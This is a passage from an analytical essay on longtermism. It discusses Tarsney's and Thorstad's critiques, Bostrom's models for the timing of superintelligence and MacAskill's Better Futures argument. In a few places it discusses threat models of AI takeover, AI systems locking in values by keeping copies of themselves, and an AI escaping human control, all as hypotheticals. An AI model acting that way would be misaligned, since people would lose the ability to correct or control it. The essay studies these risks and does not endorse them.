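"Mistakes" is too strong a word for these assumptions. The first two matter much less if the risk soon becomes very low, because cutting this century's risk then cuts the total by almost as much. Calling the third a mistake relies on projecting birth rates for centuries, which is also a bold prediction about the far future. Thorstad thinks that neither high-birth-rate groups nor new technology is likely to reverse the decline, since washing machines and fertility treatment haven't. But he accepts that digital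 minds could be different, because people could program them to multiply. Powerful AI makes a large future population more plausible, though that population might not be human.

In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, Thorstad agreed that some longtermist projects, such as preventing pandemics, do real good. He denies that they are the best use of the money once these corrections are made. This is a much milder conclusion than calling these projects pointless, and it does not affect the case for doing the work to protect people alive today.

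### Effects that wash out

Even a successful project may affect only a small part of the future it was meant to save. Suppose AI safety work prevents humanity's extinction in 2040, but a plague kills everyone in 5000. From then on, the world is the same as it would have been without the work. The difference would also disappear if another intelligent species evolved after human extinction and built an equally good civilisation.

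Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), calls these "nullifying events" and builds a model around them. In the model, a philanthropist can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, which would add 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing existential risk. The second option would slightly raise the chance that humanity still exists in a thousand years, and the benefit after that would last until the first nullifying event.

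Tarsney chooses cautious numbers. He assumes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, humanity's chance of lasting that long would rise by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of all that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If humanity stays on Earth and enjoys 6 billion years of healthy life every year, the project is worth

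2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion = 0.00012 years of healthy life for each year that its effect lasts

To match the 10,000 years from public health, the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average. If humanity settles the stars, the number of people grows roughly with the cube of time, and the effect doesn't have to last nearly as long:

| Assumptions | Work on existential risk does more good if nullifying events happen less than once every |
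|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth | 83 million years |
| It settles the stars at a tenth of the speed of light | 7,400 years |
| It settles them twenty times more slowly | 69,000 years |
| It stays in the Solar System, with 100 times today's welfare, and $1 million cuts the risk by one in 10 billion | 170 years |

The third row comes from Thorstad, who points out that settlers would probably take about a thousand years to fill one planet before moving to the next. The last row shows how much the result depends on how far the money reduces the risk. Greaves and MacAskill's guess implies that $1 million cuts the risk by one in 100 million, half a million times more than Tarsney assumes. With that figure, an Earth with today's population would also need the effect to last only about 170 years. So people who disagree about whether to fund AI safety may be disagreeing less about the distant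 future than about whether the work will reduce the risk in the next few decades.

Tarsney concludes that the difficulty of predicting and influencing the far future is a serious problem for longtermism but doesn't defeat it. He also finds some reason to care more about the next thousands or millions of years than the next billions or trillions, since few effects are likely to last more than millions of years. He thinks preventing extinction probably has longer-lasting effects than reforming institutions or values, because later people can undo such reforms or might have made them anyway.

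His model applies to AI only if the catastrophe is prevented rather than delayed. If regulators stop one company from releasing a dangerous system and a rival releases a similar one ten years later, people alive today gain ten years, but the far future is almost no better.

### Cluelessness

Tarsney assumes that the work at least helps. The philosophers James Lenman and Hilary Greaves have asked how we could know that any action helps, given how little we can foresee. In Thorstad's example, a driver accidentally kills someone who would have founded a world government. But the victim might instead have been the founder's main opponent, or the government might have been a bad one. Even an ordinary errand can change who meets whom, and so eventually who is born.

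When there is no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones, it seems fair to ignore them. Greaves is more worried about cases with specific reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them, such as economic growth. Greaves and Tarsney note that faster growth might get humanity through the time of perils sooner. But it might also bring powerful AI sooner, when the governments and companies in charge of it have worse values than they would later. They can't tell whether faster growth would reduce existential risk or increase it.

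Preventing extinction seems less exposed to this problem because extinction is permanent, as Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Essays on Longtermism*. To see why preventing it matters in a million years, a person only has to believe that the future is more likely to be good than bad, and doesn't have to trace the events in between. Most other attempts to improve the distant future depend on much more speculative chains of cause and effect.

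This defence covers the goal but not the methods. It may be clear that AI shouldn't kill everyone, but unclear whether a particular grant makes that less likely. Safety research could speed up the race between companies, and a delay that reduces the danger from AI would also postpone any protection that AI could give against pandemics. Someone who counts only present people faces the same doubts, but has the real advantage of only having to predict effects over a few decades. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead, though it stayed above chance. Tarsney knows of no good collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead.

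Thorstad thinks the problem applies even to extinction. If people missed three important factors when they estimated the value of reducing existential risk, they have probably missed others. This is a fair reason to distrust any precise figure, but the missing factors could raise the true figure as easily as lower it. Charities that distribute malaria nets also change population, economic growth and politics in ways that nobody can trace over centuries. Comparing AI safety with malaria nets by counting only the nets' immediate benefits makes the nets' overall effect look more certain than it is.

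### Tiny chances of huge payoffs

Maximizing expected value can lead to strange choices when probabilities are very small. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving 10²⁴ lives is worth a billion lives in expectation, so it beats saving a million people for certain. Many people think it would be *fanatical* to let the million die for such a chance. Critics often say that longtermism relies on this kind of reasoning.

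The AI researchers' median estimate of the danger from AI was 5%, and a treaty that halved such a risk would have one chance in forty of saving humanity. But Greaves and MacAskill guess that a donor who gives $10,000 has only one chance in 10 billion of making the difference.

This kind of small probability comes from dividing the work among many people. If 100,000 donors each give $10,000, they raise $1 billion and together have a one in 100,000 chance of success, so each donor's share of that chance is one in 10 billion. Under a rule of ignoring any chance below one in a billion, no donor should give, but a government could fund the same programme. The right choice would also depend on whether a donor thought of the gift alone or as part of the whole. If the programme is worth funding, the donations that make it up seem worth making too.

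Cooperation doesn't help when the future that would make the spending so valuable is itself very unlikely. Tarsney considers a one-in-a-million chance that humanity both settles the stars and becomes so stable that nullifying events happen at most once in a million years. Even with his cautious figure for what $1 million achieves, spending it on reducing existential risk is then worth 47 times as much as spending it on public health. He then adds a one-in-a-million chance that the settlers surround the stars with computers running vast numbers of happy simulated minds, along with a small chance of faster settlement. These additions raise the ratio to about 160 billion. Nearly all of that value comes from a combination of assumptions with about one chance in a trillion of being true, multiplied by a minute chance that the money makes any difference.

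Tarsney suggests a rough test, which is to leave out the very best and very worst outcomes, up to some small probability, and see whether the best choice changes. On cautious assumptions, leaving out outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less might be enough to make public health the better choice, while on more hopeful ones it might take 10⁻⁸ or more. He doesn't know what probability is too small to count, and there is no agreed answer. He thinks a choice like the philanthropist's is a borderline case under a theory he had proposed in a 2020 paper, which sometimes allows people to ignore tiny chances.

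*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, denies that longtermists must rely on tiny probabilities. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. This is a persuasive warning against extreme confidence, but at any constant risk above a few in a million per century, the chance of lasting that long is practically zero. Beckstead's claim therefore implies a reasonable chance that the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there, as in the time of perils hypothesis.

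A donor can avoid fanaticism about the future by leaving out space settlement and simulated minds. The costs per life in the table on lasting safety already exclude both, since they are based on only 10 billion people per century, and a 10% chance of lasting safety is not tiny. But those costs also depend on the guess that $1 billion cuts the risk by one in 100,000. If it cuts the risk by only a thousandth as much, malaria nets save more lives per dollar unless the chance of lasting safety is above about 25%.

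## Do present and future people need different AI policies?

Alexander's claim that longtermists and other people will rarely disagree in practice is hardest to defend on when to build superintelligence. A delay could give researchers time to make it safer, which would help both present and future people. But people alive today would age and die during the delay, and a superintelligence might have saved them. For people born in 2500, it hardly matters whether superintelligence arrived in 2030 or 2060, as long as it didn't ruin the world.

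### A risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what timing would be best if we count only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else now alive will die within decades. Other writers have compared it to Russian roulette.

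His simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy worldwide is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate a life would last 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

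(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be 98.6%.

Bostrom later said it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model, which only compares average years of life and leaves out the option of waiting for a safer moment.

### Waiting for safer AI

In his next model, people can wait. One person in 40 dies each year before the launch, and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting makes sense until another year of ordinary deaths costs more than another year of safety work gains. Let m be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), n the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk falls. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk has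 fallen to

(m − n) ÷ (m + r) = 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304 ≈ 19%

If the risk starts at 20%, it reaches this level in eight months. If it starts at 5%, waiting only costs lives.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If safety work removes 90% of the risk each year, a starting risk of 50% justifies a wait of only 1.7 years, because the work is soon done. If it removes only 1% a year, launching at once is best for the same starting risk, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits are justified when the starting risk is very high and progress is fairly slow.

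Bostrom then adds assumptions one at a time. If people discount their own later years at 3% a year, they should wait longer to launch, because the centuries they might gain count for less while the years they risk losing soon keep almost their full weight. If life will become twice as good, they should be more eager to launch. Risk aversion makes them more cautious, since ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390.

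These are the best waiting times if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it:

| Assumption | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount later years by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life becomes twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
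| People are averse to risk | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The prospect of a better life after launch shortens the wait only up to a point. With this discount rate and this rate of safety progress, people should wait if the risk is above about 34%, however wonderful that life would be, because waiting improves their chance of reaching it. If the risk starts at 50% or 80%, even the cautious people in the bottom row launch while it is still about 21%.

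### A late pause

Safety probably won't improve at a steady rate. Researchers can learn only so much before they have the system they are worried about. Once they have it, they can test it, change it and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready and a pause before its wide release. He does not rely on a sharp distinction between AGI and superintelligence.

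In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI arrives, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, before slowing again. If the risk is 20% today, the best pause lasts about nine months. If people could also choose how quickly to build AGI, they should build it immediately and then pause for about 16 months. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

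The pause is more useful if systems are safety tested during it, since people can release a system that keeps passing and hold back one that keeps failing. The pause should be shorter if AI systems that fall just short of AGI make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons. It should be longer if people become less likely to die while they wait. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to delay AGI for 50 years if treatments were about to slow ageing by 90%, because most people now alive could still expect to live to see AGI.

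### Ten years, two answers

As an illustration, suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that waiting ten years would cut this to 10%. With Bostrom's death rates, the average person alive today can expect:

- Launching now: 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years
- Waiting: 9 years during the wait + 0.78 × 0.9 × 1,400 ≈ 990 years

If one person in 40 dies each year, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.78. Waiting ten years therefore carries a 22% chance of death, which is higher than the 20% chance from launching now. Even if waiting removed the AI risk completely, people could expect to live only about 1,100 years.

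The far-future case favours waiting, because a ten-year delay raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 90%. If a successful launch would lead to 10¹⁶ future lives, that increase is worth 10¹⁵ lives in expectation. The loss from the delay is tiny by comparison. Other people will be born and live in place of those who die, and a civilisation that might last 100 million years starts its best period ten years late.

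Bostrom himself gave the classic version of this argument in 2003. He wrote that galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years (1% of a billion years is ten million). By that standard, cutting the risk by ten percentage points, as in the example, would justify a delay of 100 million years.

### How many people die during the wait?

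The present-people result depends on the assumption that one person in 40 dies each year, which makes waiting look worse than it is. At that rate, the world would lose about 200 million people annually. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. People have an average of 40 years left, but most are fairly young and will die decades from now, so fewer than a fortieth will die this year.

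At a death rate of 0.8% a year, 92% of people survive the ten years. Waiting then gives the average person about 1,170 years of life, compared with 1,120 from launching now, so present people should wait too. If the starting risk is 20%, the best wait becomes about eleven years instead of eight months. Bostrom's other assumptions can still shorten the wait. Someone who discounts later years at 3% and expects life to become twice as good should wait only about two years, even at the lower death rate.

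An average also hides large differences between people. A healthy ten-year-old is almost certain to live another ten years and would gain roughly 150 years of life expectancy by waiting. An 80-year-old with an even chance of surviving that long would lose almost 500 years. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off usually favors launching sooner. Even people who count only the living therefore have to decide whose interests come first.

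The far-future case has a limit of its own on waiting, since something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites a simple model that Binder published in 2021, in which humanity should wait until the background danger grows faster than the AI risk falls. For an illustration, suppose that other dangers have a 0.08% chance of ending humanity each year, or about 8% in a century, and that a successful launch would remove them. The best time to launch is then when the AI risk has fallen to about 0.75%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the waits are:

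| Risk of launching now | Present people, 1 in 40 dying each year | Present people, 0.8% dying each year | Far-future case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 3 years |
| 5% | None | None | 18 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 31 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 19 years | 40 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 24 years | 44 years |

The longer waits in the third column are somewhat too long, because people now alive will be older by then and die at a higher rate. Using a realistic death rate still removes much of the disagreement at high risks, but none at 5%, the AI researchers' median estimate. At that risk, the interests of present people favour launching immediately, while the far-future case favours waiting 18 years.

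Faster safety research would narrow the gap between the two waiting times. If it removed 90% of the remaining risk each year, a starting risk of 20% would justify waiting 1.3 years in Bostrom's model and 2.8 years on the far-future case.

### What if it doesn't cure ageing?

Almost all of the benefit to present people comes from living for centuries. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years of life, rather than the 40 they would have without it, the highest risk worth taking in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 33%. In the ten-year example, launching now would then give 48 years and waiting about 51, even with one person in 40 dying each year. At that death rate, launching now would be better only if superintelligence raised the average person's remaining life to about 89 years or more.

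But launching now would still be better even if superintelligence had only a 4% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, because their average would be about 94 years. The case for an early launch can therefore rely on small chances of huge benefits, as critics say longtermism does. Here the benefit is a very long life rather than a very large population. Risk aversion and discounting both weaken the case for an early launch.

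Other people doubt that extra centuries would be worth much to anyone who has already had a full life of about seventy years. Bostrom accepts that on this view the best delay would be considerably longer. He replies that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which he assumes superintelligence would cure. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value being alive, but weak evidence of how much extra centuries would be worth to them.

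Several readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that there may be safer ways to live longer, such as ordinary medical research or cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom calculates what would happen if death rates fell before the launch, but doesn't estimate how likely this is. He agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. Research on ageing therefore also benefits longtermists, because it would make people less impatient for superintelligence.

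His model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. One reader thought the people controlling a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else forever. A person who fears living for 1,400 years under such a regime has much less reason to hurry.

### Who gets the extra years?

The calculations assume that everyone will receive the extra years. A reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did. A successful launch would then raise average life expectancy from 40 years to about 40.0005. Once the risk of killing everyone is included, a launch would raise the average only if that risk were below about one in 78,000. This is an extreme case, because treatments often get cheaper and a superintelligence might make them almost free. But anyone who relies on the average has to explain why the benefits will spread widely.

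Another reader's objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows his probability of doom to be read as the share of people who die. In the simplest model, a launch that is certain to kill 97% of humanity and give each survivor 1,400 years of life is exactly as good as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the second is worse, because it will probably leave nobody alive.

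Bostrom replied that the simplest model ignores how benefits are distributed, and that his conclusion was only about life expectancy. He also thought there may be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to advance. This difference is real, but it doesn't entitle a company to risk other people's lives.

### What people want besides a longer life

Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, argued in reply to the paper that people alive today want more than healthy years. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Counting only their years of life leaves out these wishes.

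Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but he thinks these wishes may roughly cancel out. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. This is a reasonable answer about relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't address people's wish for humanity to continue after them, which no comparable wish offsets. He told Kulveit that this wish belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had put off.

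Even a little concern for future generations changes the results a great deal. One reader rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best launch date moves from eight months away to eleven years away. People still expect about 1,008 years of life, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. If they would give up half of their life expectancy, they should wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table.

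This is the best objection to the idea that people alive today need a rapid launch. Someone can reject longtermism and still accept living a thousand years instead of 1,120 so that there will be grandchildren. People would need to care much more about future generations to accept a delay that meant their own death, as a ten-year delay would for many old people.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is angrier in *Full speed ahead!*, where he calls Bostrom's statement that he is considering only existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for speed and then disown the recommendation. He says the thought of policymakers reading Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent before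 anyone takes such a risk, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Bostrom wrote that the paper does not "on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and in the forum version he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. He told critics that he wouldn't defend its moral stance as the correct one. He thinks it might be one part of a more complicated view, and that it is normal in philosophy to work out what each part implies. On the surgery comparison, he said that a patient can use an analysis of the odds and still make the final decision.

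These replies answer the charge that he endorses everything the models imply, but Häggström is more convincing about how people will use the paper. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on a popular economics blog, shared the abstract, which mentions the focus on existing people but not the disclaimer about policy. A reader in a hurry could easily remember only the slogan.

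### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones has studied a similar choice, but with economic growth as the main benefit. In his 2024 model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI system that speeds up growth but has a constant chance each year of causing extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. The planner should accept far more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

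An invented example, much simpler than Jones's model, helps to explain both results. Suppose that a year of life at today's income is worth six times what a person spends in it. These are the highest one-off risks of death worth taking to become richer:

| How fast extra income loses value | Ten times the income | A thousand times |
|---|---|---|
| A dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich | 28% | 54% |
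| A dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich | 13% | 14% |

In the bottom row, being ten times richer already gives people nearly everything money can, so unlimited wealth would justify hardly any more risk. In either row, doubling the length of their lives would justify a risk of up to 50%, if the added years were as good as the others.

This also casts doubt on Bostrom's assumption that life might become twice as good. If extra income loses its value as fast as in the bottom row, no amount of wealth could make a year of life more than about 17% better. The rest of the improvement would have to come from elsewhere, such as better health. In an earlier model from 2016, Jones argued that growing richer can make safety so valuable that a society should slow its growth or direct research towards saving lives.

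The case for developing AI quickly depends mostly on longer lives and only a little on greater wealth. Even longer lives are a weak reason to hurry in the far-future case, because later generations could have them anyway if humanity survives.

### Where the policies differ

Some arguments about a pause don't depend on whose lives count. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could move AI development into military projects or less careful countries. Hardware could also keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance dangerously fast once it ended. One critic replied that many of these scenarios describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms. If a pause wouldn't reduce the risk, neither present nor future people have much reason to want it.

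For people alive today, a 100-year ban on superintelligence is as bad as a permanent one, because they will die before it ends. For the far future, a 100-year delay matters very little, but a permanent ban could be an existential catastrophe if humanity needs superintelligence to reach its potential or to survive other dangers. Longtermists should therefore worry less than other people about how long a ban lasts, and more about whether anyone will ever be able to lift it.

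Alexander's claim holds up well for most current work on AI safety. Present and future people both benefit from better safety research, tests that can stop a release, and a short pause once a dangerous system exists. If the risk is as high as 50%, both should be willing to wait years. The claim fails for policies that mainly delay AI, such as a decades-long ban, when the risk is moderate and safety work is slow. Bostrom points out that taxes on data centres and limits on chip exports also slow AI down, so the same disagreement could affect laws that people don't usually think of as a pause.

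How much this matters depends on what counts as the interests of people alive today. If only their own years of life count, and superintelligence would probably cure ageing for nearly everyone, the best time to build it could differ by decades depending on whether we prioritise present or future people. If their hopes for their descendants also count, the difference may be much smaller. MacAskill has warned that people who aren't longtermists may come to favour faster AI development, and a believable promise of a cure for ageing would give many of them a good reason to.

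## Should longtermists aim for survival or for a better future?

Almost every moral view condemns human extinction, if only because eight billion people would die. Permanent losses that kill nobody are harder to condemn. If AI made everyone healthy and comfortable, and a world government then made today's laws and customs permanent, people alive now would lose very little, and many would be delighted. We can call this a catastrophe only if we care about what people might otherwise have done over the next million years.

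Longtermists have to choose between making humanity's survival more likely and improving the future if humanity does survive. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that the second aim deserves roughly as much priority as the first.

### Survival times quality

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell set out the model behind this claim in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). Forethought is the research organisation where MacAskill works. They approximate the expected value of the future as

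S × F

S is the chance that no event by 2100 locks humanity into a nearly worthless future. F is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the value of the "best feasible" future. That future is so good that the estimated chance of anything better is only one in 10,000.

Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible one. There are several ways to raise this:

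- Make survival certain: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10
- Double the quality of the surviving future: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- Make the surviving future as good as possible: 0.8 × 1 = 0.80

Making survival certain adds 0.02, while doubling the quality adds 0.08, four times as much, and perfecting it adds 0.72, 36 times as much. MacAskill gives the same 2%, 72% and factor of 36 in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). He adds that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain, which is correct because 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.10 both equal 0.10.

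More generally, perfect quality adds S(1 − F) and certain survival adds (1 − S)F. Quality is the bigger problem whenever S is higher than F:

| Chance of survival (S) | Quality if we survive (F) | Gain from perfect quality ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

The first row describes someone who expects a surviving civilisation to do very well. The other rows use MacAskill and Trammell's numbers, which give a ratio of about 100.

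These ratios compare whole problems, and nobody knows how to solve either one completely. F is also low partly because the best feasible future is so valuable. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use, a happy civilisation that never left the solar system would have far less than 0.1% of the best feasible value, since humanity could in principle reach about 10²² stars. MacAskill and Trammell treat anything that close to zero as a failure to survive, so by their definition this happy civilisation would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves and Tarsney accept the same consequence in a footnote. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the *Better Futures* essays with MacAskill, warned readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026) not to imagine such a future as barren, because all the joy and freedom in it would be real and it could be far better than the world today.

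Multiplying two averages also ignores any connection between the two quantities. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are still 10% and 20%. But if our work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world (38 ÷ 40). The future we saved is worth only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% the simple model implies.

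Reducing risk could also improve the future. A user of the EA Forum, a site for discussing effective altruism, noted in a 2025 *Discussion Thread* that large cuts in risk might require a lot of international cooperation, which could itself lead to a better world. MacAskill and Trammell consider their own argument stronger, though they call the matter debatable.

### A narrow target

It isn't obvious why a rich and safe civilisation with advanced technology would achieve only a tenth of what it could. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a very good future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The expedition will probably succeed if the island is large and close, if the crew navigates well, or if only a few of its boats have to arrive. They think the island is small, because a future has to go well in many respects at once and one serious moral mistake can ruin most of its value. In an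 invented example where value is the product of five factors, a civilisation that scores 60% on each achieves only about 8% of the best possible value.

Bostrom suggested that many reasonably good civilisations might improve until they were close to the best. If so, nearly every future would be either almost worthless or almost perfect, and people who care about the long term should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb Bostrom called "Maxipok". In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could discover what is good and ignore it, or could make sure never to hear the arguments. Different groups might also settle different parts of space, some with excellent values and some with terrible ones, which would leave the future as a whole somewhere in between.

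They also show how Maxipok could recommend the wrong choice. Suppose bioterrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but would permanently make the future 5% worse by reducing diversity and increasing control over citizens. The future's expected value is 99% of what it could be without the government and 95% with it, but Maxipok still favours the government. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, objected that a rule of thumb can't be false. That is fair to Bostrom, but a rule of thumb can still mislead people, as this one does when a measure that protects humanity also does permanent damage.

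Value might also have an upper limit. If a hundred billion people lived in peace, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, many people would call that nearly as good as a future could be. MacAskill himself has a similar intuition. In a written discussion on the EA Forum, the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), he considered giving up a similar utopia for a 10% chance of one 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. If value grows in proportion to size, the gamble has twice the expected value of the utopia (0.1 × 20), yet taking it seemed wrong to him.

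MacAskill and Assadi answer that even if goodness has a limit, badness doesn't seem to have one. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. A small chance of an enormous hell could then outweigh everything good about survival. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the limit to defend Maxipok, but it supports work to prevent the worst futures and gives little reason to work on turning a good future into a great one. Someone who thinks the peaceful utopia is close to the limit and expects humanity to achieve something like it might put F at 80%. If S is also 80%, the two problems are equally large.

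### Lock-in without extinction

All of this matters only if people today can permanently change F. In 2023 Greaves and Tarsney saw no clear mechanism that would make improvements in values or institutions last. MacAskill answers that AI may soon provide one. MacAskill and Assadi think humanity is at least as likely to lock in some set of values or institutions this century as to go extinct.

They describe two ways this could happen. People could have AI systems enforce a constitution, and the systems could keep backup copies of themselves and check for any change in their goals. Or space settlement could divide the stars among different groups. The distances between stars may make them much easier to defend than to attack, since defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever an invader hoped to gain. The first division of territory might then last indefinitely, along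 with the values of whoever got each part.

A series of temporary steps could lead to a permanent one. A dictator might secure power for ten years, use that time to find a way to hold on for another twenty, and have advanced AI before those twenty years ran out. So an election or a coup could matter for a very long time even if its immediate results were temporary.

At the symposium, Mogensen asked MacAskill whether the case for better futures depends on expecting lock-in soon. MacAskill replied that he thought lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. Neither had a forecast to support his view, and Mogensen said he hadn't thought about the question much.

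Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, weighs the same question without settling it. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, and AI might make rulers immortal. But new technology has also often overturned the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring a great deal of it very quickly. One reader replied that extinction isn't special in the way she assumed, because preventing it has a lasting effect only if the time of perils ends. People usually expect that to happen because humanity spreads through space, and the same spread could preserve the settlers' ideas and social structures. This doesn't quite follow, because a civilisation could be safe from extinction while its values still changed every few centuries. But anyone whose case for survival relies on a very stable future should take seriously the possibility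 that values will be stable too.

MacAskill and Assadi address another argument to people who work on AI safety. If only the end of civilisation had lasting effects, preventing an AI takeover would make no lasting difference, because a takeover would leave a civilisation in place, run by machines. A longtermist who works on AI alignment therefore already believes that it matters permanently who controls the future.

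### Neglect and tractability

A large problem may still be a poor one to work on, so effective altruists usually consider neglectedness (how little other people are doing) and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) as well as scale. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on quality is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable. They treat these as cancelling out, which leaves the hundredfold advantage in scale. Yet they conclude only that improving the future is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as survival, so they evidently don't put much trust in the multiplication.

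They expect survival to attract more support because most people don't want to die. Official values for a life imply that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Nobody would pay nearly that much to ensure that distant stars are put to good use. Some participants in the symposium doubted that an official figure for small safety decisions reflects what the public wants, and one noted that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Even so, people clearly care more about staying alive than about what happens in other galaxies.

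Much of the work on making the future better isn't neglected, though. Greaves and Tarsney point out that talented people have tried for thousands of years to change human values and institutions, in hundreds of competing directions. MacAskill and Trammell reply that a crowded field can contain neglected problems. For example, many people worry about autocracy, but very few study how to stop soldiers or officials from using AI to carry out a coup.

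Neglect can also be a sign that progress will be hard. When people already fear a danger, it may be enough to show them how large it is, but campaigners for better futures often have to make people care about something new. Some people would resist for selfish reasons, such as owners of AI systems that deserved rights. A foundation can pay for protective equipment or alignment research by itself, while rules about space or digital minds need governments to act, often several at once. Many of these decisions will also come later than the danger of an AI takeover, when AI systems may do most of the research and today's work may be out of date. It also takes years to build a new field, and MacAskill and Trammell concede that the case for the most neglected areas is weaker if human-level AI arrives in under three years.

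Their main reason for hope is the history of AI safety. About a decade before they wrote, they say, there was hardly any organisation where someone concerned about AI takeover could work, and they themselves were very sceptical that anyone could make progress. Dozens of organisations now do this work. This is encouraging, but it is only one field that grew, and fields that failed are harder to remember. Growth in jobs and funding is also not the same as a fall in risk. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view, and it is the reason he doesn't claim that improving the future comes first.

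### The proposed work

The most immediate project concerns the character of AI systems, since companies already choose which goals and values to train into their models. MacAskill and Trammell want researchers to look for values that would still produce a good future if an AI system escaped human control. If people stayed in control, the same values should lead the system to help them reason well and keep them from permanently locking in their present opinions.

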